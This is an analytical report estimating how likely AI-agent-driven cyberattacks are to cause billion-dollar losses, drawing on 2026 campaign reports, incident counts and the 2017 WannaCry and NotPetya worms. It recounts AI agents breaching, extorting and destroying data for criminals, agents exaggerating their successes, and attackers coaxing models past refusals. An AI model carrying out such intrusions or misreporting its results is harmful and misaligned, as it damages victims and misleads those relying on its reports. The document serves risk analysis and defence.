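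### Why capable states may hold back

In the espionage cases, China-linked groups broke into many organisations without any reported attempt at destruction. One reason is that spying requires the target's systems to keep working. A group that wiped a ministry's computers would lose access to its mail and alert every other victim to look for the same intruder. Meyers calls Chinese cyberespionage "industrial policy" and says its purpose is to close the gap in AI (CrowdStrike, 2026). A state that wants to copy a company's technology gains more from years of undetected access than from a day of disruption.

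Powerful states also have a lot to lose. They depend on trade, have known leaders and territory, and run much of the same software as their rivals. A worm they released could spread back and damage their own economy, as NotPetya did when it reached Russian companies. A victim that identifies the attacker could retaliate with sanctions, a cyberattack or military force.

Governments generally respond much more mildly to spying than to destructive attacks. When an interviewer asked Trump about the Chinese breaches, he replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us." A president would be very unlikely to dismiss the destruction of thousands of American companies' data in the same way. The US also has strong reasons to tolerate spying, since it spies extensively itself.

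Espionage is weak evidence that a state is willing to destroy, because major powers spy whether or not they would ever release a destructive worm. It is better evidence of capability, because spying and sabotage both require access to other people's systems. Evidence of intent to destroy would have to be more specific, such as hidden access to a system that contains little worth stealing, or malicious software designed to erase files.

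Restraint also protects less if operators don't closely control their tools. Vapor Panda's agents issued 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, far too many for a person to check. An agent could delete data or shut down a service by mistake, and the operator might find out only afterwards. The accounts of these campaigns don't mention any such accident, but more intrusions with less supervision create more opportunities for one.

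### How war and sanctions change the incentives

States at war have fewer reasons for restraint. They have less to fear from retaliation, and disrupting the enemy's economy becomes a goal in itself. Russia released NotPetya, the most damaging known worm, during its conflict with Ukraine, the worm's main target. Lewis doubts that AI will make major powers more destructive, but he limits this claim to their behaviour outside war.

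Years of peace can therefore make the long-run risk look lower than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 1% chance of launching a very damaging attack in a year of peace and a 30% chance in a year of war, and that war occurs in one year out of 20. The average yearly chance is about 2.5%, and about 60% of that comes from the years of war. An estimate based only on years of peace would be less than half the true average. War would also make several attacks likely in the same year, which violates the assumption that disasters occur independently at a steady rate.

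AI could matter more in such a year than its effect on peacetime spying suggests. A state could use agents to enter hundreds of organisations quickly, including many it had not considered worth a human team's time. It would also care less about stealth, and poor stealth is the main weakness of the current frameworks. But it would still need a destructive payload to turn that access into a loss above $1 billion.

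Extensive sanctions over North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes restrict its legal income and give it a strong reason to steal. The unfrozen part of the Binance money is worth about 14,000 times what WannaCry's payment addresses received, so a government that wants revenue has little reason to choose a worm over careful theft from one rich victim.

North Korea also needs the financial system to keep working, because it has to exchange stolen cryptocurrency for something it can spend. An attack that destroyed confidence in cryptocurrency would also reduce the value of its holdings. This gives it a reason to avoid some kinds of mass disruption, but not very large thefts. Threats are less likely to restrain North Korea than China, because a country with little foreign trade has less to lose from further sanctions.

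## Intrusions by criminals and unidentified actors

AI could change what criminals do more than what states do, because most criminals have fewer skilled people and less reason to stay hidden for years. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one hacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The targets included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers, according to Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree*. Claude scanned thousands of systems for weak points, collected passwords, picked out the most damaging files and wrote the ransom notes. It also set each demand according to the victim's finances, from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

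Even if every victim had faced a demand of $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of $1 billion. The case mattered because one person did work that had usually taken a team.

### From assistant to operator

In early 2026, AI was still mostly helping attackers do simple things more often. AI创业新闻's *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026) reports that Amazon's investigators watched a Russian-speaking criminal use commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. They considered the criminal unsophisticated and did not see the criminal exploit any vulnerabilities in the firewalls. The devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

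In April, Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group said that mass attacks run entirely by agents were not yet commonly seen (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). A month later, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding it first. Exploiting an unknown flaw against many victims at once comes much closer to causing a correlated loss than searching for weak passwords does, but nobody can say how much damage this exploit would have caused.

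### Ransomware without a person at the keyboard

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig, the cloud security company where Clark works, considers the first ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by a language model. The agent got in through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The server was missing a patch that had been available for more than a year. The agent then attacked a separate production server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

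Clark's main evidence that no human was typing is how quickly the agent corrected its mistakes. After one failed login, it took 31 seconds to diagnose the problem and send a working fix. Its code was also full of comments explaining its choices, which models routinely write and human attackers rarely do. This is good evidence that a model wrote and sent the commands, but weaker evidence that no person helped, because the agent had an administrator's password for the database and Sysdig does not know where the password came from.

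The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never stored or sent it. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records by paying, which seems right unless the operator kept a log of the agent's output. The ransom note also gave a payment address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation. The model may have copied it from its training data, although the address also belongs to a live wallet.

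Sysdig's view of the attack was probably incomplete. Clark mentions a "jail" and text planted for the agent to read, which suggests the first server was a decoy for studying attackers. He calls the second server a real production system but doesn't name its owner or say whether backups existed. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed the account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

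According to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the same operator returned later in July with purpose-built ransomware. The ransomware targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models, and protects the encryption key in a way that lets the operator recover it. Losing the key in the first attack therefore looks like a mistake that the operator fixed within weeks.

### Frameworks that anyone can download

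Attackers soon no longer needed to build their own agent. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, the framework that Vapor Panda used, as free software. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator has to supply only a target, an objective in ordinary language and a choice of AI model. A dashboard shows the agents' results and lets the operator step in.

In a 13 November alert about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, the FBI warned that people with minimal expertise could now carry out sophisticated attacks and that even small groups could run several campaigns at once. The alert, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, describes the tool as particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. Attackers mostly connect it to DeepSeek's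 cheaper models, which show no obvious safeguards when a request looks like penetration testing.

Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* notes that the alert gives no total for organisations breached, but individual cases give some idea of the scale. South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stealing about 8.2 million records, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Separately, a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code together to attack three large Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

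The alert also covers Storm-0940's attack through ConnectWise's backup service. Its figure of more than 2,250 customer accounts is the number the attackers tried to sign in to, not the number they compromised, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised accounts, about 7% of those the attackers tried.

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version, ARTEX PRO, remained available. In November the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, of which 1,608 were still open to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and careful attackers would hide theirs, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how many criminals use ARTEX.

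CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, divides an attack among 44 agents. The security company TrendAI examined a server that a CyberStrikeAI user had left exposed. The agents had tested weaknesses at 19 or more organisations in a short period, 16 of them in Japan, and had written a report on each in the same format, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Testing a weakness does not amount to a breach, so these organisations should not count as victims.

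### What $5,000 bought

The best figures on cost come from a campaign that used Cairn, an open-source program that sets agents to work on almost any problem with a defined goal. In October Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn that hackers were using for attacks and had accidentally left open to the internet. This let him watch them at work. One had stolen a large amount of credit card data, and another was trying to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

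The busiest attacker was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking online shops on 25 September. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story, reports that the hacker's instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Within about a month, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and breached more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance maker SharkNinja. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred would total 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, not counting the failures.

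Fagerland estimates that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $4 for each site tried and slightly under $50 for each company breached. The cost per attempt is far below the $50 to $10,000 that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated, but their estimate was for taking over a company's network, which is usually harder than breaking into a website.

The $50 covers only tokens, and TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* describes it as an estimate, not a confirmed bill. The figure excludes the hacker's time, the servers that ran the agents, and the work and risk of turning access into money. It also doesn't account for differences in the breaches' value. SharkNinja said the hacker reached only a separate site with product support information, and Deere had no sign that anyone had seen sensitive data. The hacker apparently wanted lasting access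 to shops' payment systems. If one breach in ten provided that access, each useful breach would have cost about $500 in tokens.

The number of breaches is also uncertain. Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's Cairn records, and only a handful of companies have acknowledged an incident. Agents can exaggerate their successes, as Claude did in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed. Still, if half of the breaches did not happen, the token cost would rise to only about $100 per actual breach.

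Some attackers pay less than the normal price for AI models because they use stolen access. Help Net Security reports that Google found underground shops selling access to leading models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. In the worst cases, thieves ran up $1 million in charges on a victim's account before anyone stopped them. An estimate of an attacker's spending can therefore leave out charges billed to someone else.

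Safeguards can also push attackers towards weaker models. The security company Acronis found a Taiwanese operator directing 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to find or exploit weaknesses, so the operator turned to less capable models on rented hardware, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. This seems to conflict with Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which found that most of the attackers it studied could get models to help without sophisticated tricks. The attackers may have used different models or asked for different kinds of help.

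The Taiwanese operator's agents identified targets at 45 Thai universities and took data from three of them (about 7%). The Cairn hacker breached about 8% of sites, and Storm-0940 breached at least 7% of the ConnectWise accounts. These figures measure different things, and their closeness is probably a coincidence. But in all three cases, the agents seem to fail mostly and make up for it by trying many targets. This is evidence that the number of attempts, in the formula for the yearly rate of disasters, has risen greatly, with a modest success rate.

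### From a patch to an attack

In November, Google reported finding a server running a system it calls exploit_agent. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, identifies the flaw the patch removed, then writes and launches an exploit, without human approval at any step. The operators seem to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no group or state. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the attribution to Russian speakers rests on Russian comments in the code, which are weak evidence of the operators' nationality and no evidence of government involvement.

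Google and Sysdig both claim to have found a first, so the label depends on what counts as fully automated. JADEPUFFER reused old flaws, whereas exploit_agent can write an exploit for a flaw that became public the same day. The server held data from victims, so at least some of the operators' attacks had worked, but Google's findings as reported include no success rate. AI-written exploits often fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online and most did not work.

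A campaign against the printing software PaperCut gives firmer evidence of what such an attack can achieve. Its maker released emergency patches on 27 August. On 31 August an attacker started using AI to develop exploits in a private test network, and less than four hours later was running commands on victims' servers, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG MF* found that the attacker then used hundreds of AI agents to compromise at least 440 servers.

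Those patches were four days old when the attacker began, so quick installation would have protected the victims. A system that starts work as soon as a patch appears would deprive defenders of most of those four days. Google has also seen criminals complete a mass exploitation campaign in six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Many organisations take longer than that to test an update.

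### Old weaknesses, attacked faster

On 26 November the head of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers had used AI agents against five Swiss organisations and had broken into four. Three of the five were operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water, and the attackers broke into two of those. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that the attackers are unknown and that the agency reported no major disruption.

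The four-out-of-five figure can't be generalized to all attacks, because the victims came forward voluntarily and most failed attempts probably go unreported. Two days earlier, the agency had said that every attack it knew of had succeeded, and it hasn't explained the change. The infrastructure cases show that agents can get into operators' computer systems, but an intruder who can read a utility's email would still need to do much more to cut off its customers' water.

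The attackers mostly used familiar weaknesses. The Swiss agency says agents often scan for known, unpatched flaws. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The weaknesses it lists are passwords left in published code, missing login checks and badly configured systems. TrendAI's researchers concluded that attackers can now do more work but still look for easy ways in.

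Attackers relied on such weaknesses before these frameworks existed. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that flaws in other companies' software, mostly known ones, accounted for 44.5% of the break-ins it examined from the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. Weak or missing passwords accounted for another 27.2%. Google thinks attackers were moving to faster and more automated methods, but the data cover only some of its customers, and such a large change in six months may partly reflect which cases Google saw.

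If agents mainly exploit known weaknesses, defenders can stop much of this activity with measures they already understand. If so, the exploits in most of these cases also provide little evidence about the risk of a new worm, which requires a powerful flaw in very common software. The PaperCut exploit comes closest to meeting that requirement. The software runs with the highest Windows privileges by default, but an organisation needs few print servers, so the exploit could almost certainly reach far fewer than the 10 million systems in GovAI's definition of an elite exploit.

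Human skill still matters too. Cisco Talos found that beginners could produce malicious tools with AI but had limited success with them, while experts built much more sophisticated ones. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign in which a DeepSeek agent found targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from flaws that the attacker exploited by hand. These findings support Lim's view that people who are already skilled gain the most. The firewall case better supports Lewis, who expects attackers with few resources to gain the most.

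Google noted that current frameworks lack stealth, but this matters less for criminals than for spies, because criminals may need only a few hours inside a network. India's computer emergency response team found that, in one campaign against financial firms, AI agents had cut the time from first access to final damage from days to a few hours. An alert during such an attack helps only if someone can respond immediately.

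As with the spying campaigns, careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the known cases. Fagerland, Google, TrendAI and Acronis each found their evidence on servers that attackers had left unsecured, so skilled users may be doing more damage with these tools than the known cases suggest.

### How close the losses come to $1 billion

None of these criminal cases has a reported loss close to $1 billion. In India, attackers triggered unauthorised payments at banks and financial technology companies, and one government agency described the sums as "multi-crore", according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A crore is 10 million rupees, or a little over $100,000, so $1 billion is roughly 9,000 crore. The authorities have not published a total.

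Losses from stolen data are harder to judge. For the Korean ring's theft to cost $1 billion, each of the 8.2 million records would have to cause about $120 of harm, which seems unlikely for ordinary personal details. The Israeli security company Gambit Security reported that attacks on 25 firms in September led to the theft of details from at least 600,000 payment cards (TVN24, *Włamał się do ponad 100 firm. Wydał na to pięć tysięcy dolarów*). Losses would have to average about $1,700 per card to reach $1 billion.

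Total losses in a year can approach the threshold without any large event. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. These losses average about $40,000 per complaint and include scams that involved no break-in.

The lack of a disaster so far is only slightly reassuring, because criminals had used ARTEX for only about four months by the end of November. Even if the chance of a billion-dollar attack were 50% per year, there would be about a 79% chance of seeing none in four months. Some losses also take a long time to become public.

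The JADEPUFFER case raises the separate concern that an agent may destroy data even when its operator wants a ransom. Clark estimates that rebuilding one trained AI model costs $75,000 to $500,000. Suppose a victim without backups faces the higher cost and a criminal demands $150,000. If the victim can pay for a working decryption key, the $150,000 is a transfer to the criminal rather than a loss of real value. Without a key, the victim loses the $500,000 model and any ransom it paid. The lack of a key makes little difference to a victim with good backups.

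Under these assumptions, a missing key roughly triples the loss for the least prepared victims, but it would still take 2,000 of them to reach $1 billion. The total loss therefore depends much more on the number of victims than on the key. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI and the law* that a machine can cheaply repeat the same attack on thousands of organisations with the same weakness, so that they all suffer losses at the same time. At the Cairn hacker's rate, the tokens for 2,000 breaches would cost about $100,000, which many criminal groups could afford. But that hacker took about a month to breach 100 companies, and wiping a product support site would cost its owner very little.

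The PaperCut attacker was better placed to do serious harm because they had the highest privileges on 440 servers of a type that usually connects to the system managing an organisation's user accounts. If each server had belonged to a different organisation, and each organisation had lost $500,000, the damage would have been $220 million. At the same loss per server, a similar attack on software with five times as many exposed servers would cause more than $1 billion in damage, even without a worm.

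Criminals who want money have good reason to keep their victims' data recoverable. Victims stop paying once they learn that payment doesn't restore their data, which is presumably why JADEPUFFER's operator adopted a recoverable key. The greater danger comes from people who want to destroy data and from those who never check what their agents have written. Lim's two ransomware families with identical encryption flaws show how different attackers can get the same mistake from a model. If a popular framework contained such a mistake, victims of many unrelated gangs could permanently lose their data, even if every gang had intended to restore it after payment.

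## Counts of incidents, exploited flaws and claims

Single cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common, so several organisations have tried to count attacks. Almost every count published in 2026 rose steeply. But the counts measure very different things, and some can rise when defenders do better.

### A database of published reports

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a public database of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. It contained 289 incidents on 17 November 2026. Its creator spent only a few weeks building it, according to the newsletter that announced it, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026).

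| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the hacking itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Miessler grades the evidence that attackers used AI in 289 incidents. He calls 146 cases confirmed, meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. In another 110, the evidence is strong but indirect, such as code with comments in a model's style. The remaining 33 are only suspected, and some of those rest on the attacker's own claim. Even a confirmed case can depend on a single company's account. Only 57 of the incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers.

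AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and assisted a person in 197. The 25 cases seem to contradict Nambiar of Google, who said in early November that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, but the two sources probably define autonomy differently. For example, only one of them might count an agent as autonomous if it carries out every step after a person picks the target.

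The entries also vary greatly in size. All five from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, and one was a fake kidnapping. Several from 2024 are attempts to impersonate chief executives. Each operation counts once, so a campaign against 200 organisations adds the same amount to the total as one fraudulent phone call.

The number of reports depends on how many attacks occur and on the share that somebody notices, links to AI and writes about. Reports in 2026 were already 6.6 times the total for 2024. If the share reported had tripled, attacks would have only slightly more than doubled. Nobody knows that share for either year. One announcement can also create several entries. Five of the 27 incidents in 2024, all from February and about different groups' use of ChatGPT, appear to come from a single disclosure.

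The share of reported AI-assisted attacks in which AI did some of the hacking rose from zero to 45% in two years. This is harder to explain by publicity than the rise in the total, because if journalists and security companies had reported more attacks of every kind, the share would have stayed about the same. Some of the increase could still come from selective reporting, since an attack run by agents makes a better story than a scam email written by a chatbot. But the increase fits the investigated cases, in which AI moved from helping attackers to operating their tools.

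Miessler also tracks 154 open-source frameworks for AI-driven hacking. He found 14 of them in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven in confirmed breaches. The number of available tools is a poor guide to how many of them attackers use, although some use surely goes undetected.

### Incidents reported by insurance clients

Companies with cyber insurance have a financial reason to report an attack whether or not it makes the news. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 48 incidents in the last two weeks of May 2026 and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to a Reuters story published by CNA.

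If incidents occurred independently and at a constant rate, the chance of such an uneven split would be far below one in 10,000. But they aren't independent, because a breach at one supplier can lead dozens of its customers to report an incident in the same week. One example is the attack through ConnectWise's backup service, which was in the news in October. Marsh's figures also cover only two fortnights, and a broker that gains clients will receive more reports even if each client's risk is unchanged.

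The link to AI rests on the judgement of Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada. She said Marsh could attribute "a significant number" of the incidents to AI because there were signs of attackers using agents to find vulnerabilities. She gave no number or method, and she also blamed organisations for taking longer to contain attacks.

A reported incident may do too little damage for the insurance policy to pay anything, and Marsh gave no loss amounts. The same story includes a forecast by the data company GlobalData that cyber insurance premiums worldwide will rise by 6.9% in 2026 and 10% in 2027. That is far less than the increase in Marsh's incidents, but it is at most weak evidence that insurers don't expect their costs to double, because premiums also depend on competition and on how many companies buy cover.

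### Intrusions that CrowdStrike attributes to agents

CrowdStrike calls a campaign "agentic" when AI agents make decisions and execute commands, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). This is a stricter test than whether an attacker used AI at all. The Vanguard USA reports that the company observed roughly 45 such attacks in September and 126 in October by the 29th, when it published its Vapor Panda findings.

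The increase depends partly on what counts as one attack. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations from a single ARTEX controller in the second half of October. If CrowdStrike counts each organisation separately, that operator could account for much of the rise. CrowdStrike had also recently learned to recognise ARTEX by the traces it leaves, so it may have identified attacks in October that it would have missed in August.

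In early September, Meyers also gave a count of attackers rather than attacks. He said CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 "agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that. The figure comes from *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), an interview that a paid media partner recorded at CrowdStrike's own conference. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attackers, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but it also sees inside far more networks than most researchers do.

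CrowdStrike (2026) reported in February that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89% in a year. As worded, this figure covers all operations by groups that use AI, including attacks in which AI played little or no part. If a group started using a chatbot to write emails, all of its operations could be added to the total.

CrowdStrike's notification data suggest that agents ran only a small minority of the attacks it saw, even in October. The company sends its customers more than 36,000 notifications a year, each about a likely malicious incident, according to ASIS International. That is about 3,000 a month, so 126 agentic attacks would be roughly 4% of a typical month's notifications and 45 would be 1.5%. The comparison is loose because one attack may produce several notifications.

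Agents also didn't cause an obvious surge in the total before then. CrowdStrike's annual threat hunting report, published on 3 August, found that overall intrusion activity had risen by about 4%, compared with 27% the year before. SiliconANGLE notes that the new total includes automated attacks that earlier editions left out, so growth on the old definition may have been lower. This is good evidence against a large AI-driven increase up to mid-2026, at least among CrowdStrike's customers. It can't rule out a later increase, because ARTEX came out only in July.

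### Flaws that attackers exploit

In a September 2026 analysis, Google found that the numbers of disclosed vulnerabilities and of exploits had both nearly doubled between January and August. It also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security.

A jump from 8 to 22 is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but some increase was likely without any new AI ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found a 42% rise in zero-day exploitation from 2024 to 2025 and said this pattern predated the use of frontier AI to find flaws. At that rate, Google's figure would have averaged about 11 a month in 2026, and August would be about twice the expected number instead of nearly three times. August may also turn out to be a peak.

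Better detection raises this count too. A zero-day enters the data only when someone catches an attacker using it, and defenders with AI may catch more of these attacks. Counts of exploits also include many that don't work, such as the hundreds that appeared after the PHP patches in October.

Of all these series, the number of exploited zero-days is the most closely tied to the cause of a very large loss, since a fast-spreading worm needs a powerful exploit that few victims have patched against. But the total counts a flaw in a product with 5,000 users the same as one in Windows, so a year with 200 exploited zero-days in obscure products could be much safer than a year with one very powerful exploit.

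### Flaws that anyone finds

Most published vulnerabilities are never used in an attack. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about 10 critical flaws a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Their count includes every sufficiently severe flaw in the US government's database, whoever found it. The later figure covers less than seven weeks.

The longer series also shows an earlier increase, from about seven a day in 2018–21 to 10 a day in the next four years. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that both increases may be related to new AI tools for programmers, such as GitHub Copilot in 2021 and Mythos in 2026. AI could raise the count by helping people write more software, some of it flawed, or by helping them find flaws that were already there. New flaws give attackers more to exploit, whereas finding an old flaw usually leads to a patch.

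CrowdStrike's count of all published flaws, including non-critical ones, shows a similar acceleration. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike counted 48,000 flaws for 2025, up 20% from the year before, and 43,000 for the part of 2026 it had covered, up 62%. June 2026 alone had 7,400, almost twice as many as June 2025.

Much of this increase probably comes from defenders. In Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* (2026), Dray Agha of the security company Huntress attributes it largely to AI systems and says big technology companies are using them to test their own products. The jump in Firefox's security fixes is an example. A rising count may therefore mean that software is getting safer, as long as users install the patches.

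Severity scores also leave out the number of machines that run the flawed software, which is the property that matters most for correlated loss. A flaw scores close to 10 if it is easy to exploit, needs no special access and lets an attacker do severe damage, such as taking full control of a machine. The flaw in the imaginary invoice program could therefore score as high as an identical one in software that runs on a billion computers.

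### What it would take to measure AI's effect

Suppose a security company records 1,000 intrusions in one year and 1,040 in the next, and finds that AI agents ran 150 of the second year's. The total rose by only 40, so attackers would probably have carried out many of those 150 by hand without agents. Even the increase of 40 might be ordinary growth. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would need to know how many attacks there would have been without it, and they know of no otherwise similar group of attackers without access to AI to use as a comparison.

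Incident counts would first need a denominator, the total number of attacks, by any method, on a fixed set of organisations. A company could publish intrusions per 1,000 customers, using the same definitions every year. Decoy systems could also help, because they record attacks that no victim reports. Amazon's decoys captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA. If Amazon kept the same decoys running for years, it could measure changes in the number of attempts and in the share made by agents. But it would learn little about damage, because decoys hold nothing of value.

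Researchers would also have to distinguish attacks run by AI from others, which is difficult when people and agents share the work. In a campaign against schools and universities that Kaspersky investigated, the attackers broke in by hand and then installed an agent, which took over administrators' accounts within three to four days (Help Net Security). In another case, a hacker's AI-led attacks failed but the same person's manual attacks succeeded. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) classifies this second case as an AI incident in a machine-written summary. Labelling attacks only as "AI used" or "AI not used" would put both cases in the same category, although AI contributed to the confirmed damage only in the first.

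Recording which steps the AI completed, and whether the attack would have failed without them, would be more useful. Comparing a group's attacks before and after it adopts AI could help show whether the AI was necessary. CrowdStrike first saw Vapor Panda use AI in October 2026, when the group also began attacking pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence organisations. The timing suggests that AI may have helped the group expand, but the group may have adopted ARTEX because it had already been told to pursue more targets.

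Finally, each event needs a loss figure, including the many that cost almost nothing. An incident tracker at MIT rates the severity of harm in ten categories, but a language model assigns the ratings from reports that people submit to the AI Incident Database. Severity ratings could help researchers find the worst cases, but they can't replace figures from victims' accounts or insurers' payments.

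The lack of loss figures matters most for rare disasters. If Binance had been one of the clients behind Marsh's 105 incidents, and the other 104 had cost $1 million each, the Binance theft would have cost about $3.5 billion after the freezes, more than 30 times the $104 million total for the others. Leaving it out would have lowered the count by only one.

None of these series shows that losses per incident have grown. Marsh, CrowdStrike and Google count events without adding up the damage, and the FBI's $893 million for complaints that mention AI is a one-year total made up mostly of much smaller losses. Together, the counts make it likely that attackers used agents much more often in the second half of 2026. In the formula for the yearly rate of disasters, this is evidence of more attempts and perhaps more successes, but not of a larger share of successes causing more than $1 billion in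 damage.

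## The record of past losses and the statistics of rare events

Incident counts are a poor guide to damage, so estimating how often a cyberattack costs more than $1 billion requires studying the few that have. The clearest cases are two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya.

### Two worms from one leak

The US National Security Agency had secretly used its EternalBlue exploit for at least five years before it leaked. The exploit attacked the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. Many organisations still had not installed the patch or were running versions of Windows that no longer got free updates.

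WannaCry started spreading on 12 May. Each infected computer scanned its own network and the internet for others with the same flaw, so nobody had to click on anything. The worm encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days. It infected roughly 230,000 computers in about seven hours. Victims included English hospitals and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, where it reached 90% of systems.

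Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry checked whether a certain gibberish web address led to a live page, and stopped if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it for a small fee. Most new encryption then stopped, but firewalls kept some computers from reaching the address, and they lost their files anyway. Nobody outside the group that wrote the worm knows why the check was there. Halstead and Righetti suggest that the group may have wanted some control over the spread. Versions without the check appeared within days, but by then many organisations had had time to install the patch. Others still hadn't a year later, and in August 2018 a variant forced the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to shut down several factories.

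NotPetya followed on 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian public holiday. Russian military hackers had taken over the update server of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent out the worm disguised as an update. It spread within networks using EternalBlue and passwords it found on infected machines. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because nobody could recover the files. A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair.

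Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya used EternalBlue only within networks, which should have kept most of the damage in Ukraine. But foreign companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere. The worm reached the drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and every Windows system in an American hospital network. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data. One backup server survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline before the worm arrived.

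Chance had a large effect on the losses from both WannaCry and NotPetya. A researcher happened to find the web address that could stop WannaCry from spreading, and one computer in Maersk's Ukrainian office happened to run M.E.Doc, the accounting software through which NotPetya spread. With modest changes to their code, both worms could have cost far more.

### Why the damage figures differ

Halstead and Righetti's main estimate for WannaCry is about $1 billion, the low end of the $1 billion to $4 billion range they consider credible. Their main estimate for NotPetya is about $10 billion, the high end of their credible range of $3 billion to $10 billion.

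A 2023 paper by Crosignani and colleagues estimated the losses that NotPetya caused to eight companies outside Ukraine and to their customers. The eight companies had reported $1.8 billion in repair costs and lost or delayed sales. The paper compared their customers with similar firms in the same industry and country, and estimated that the customers' profits had fallen by a further $7.3 billion. The total was $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, so an estimate that covered only the infected companies would have missed 80% of the losses.

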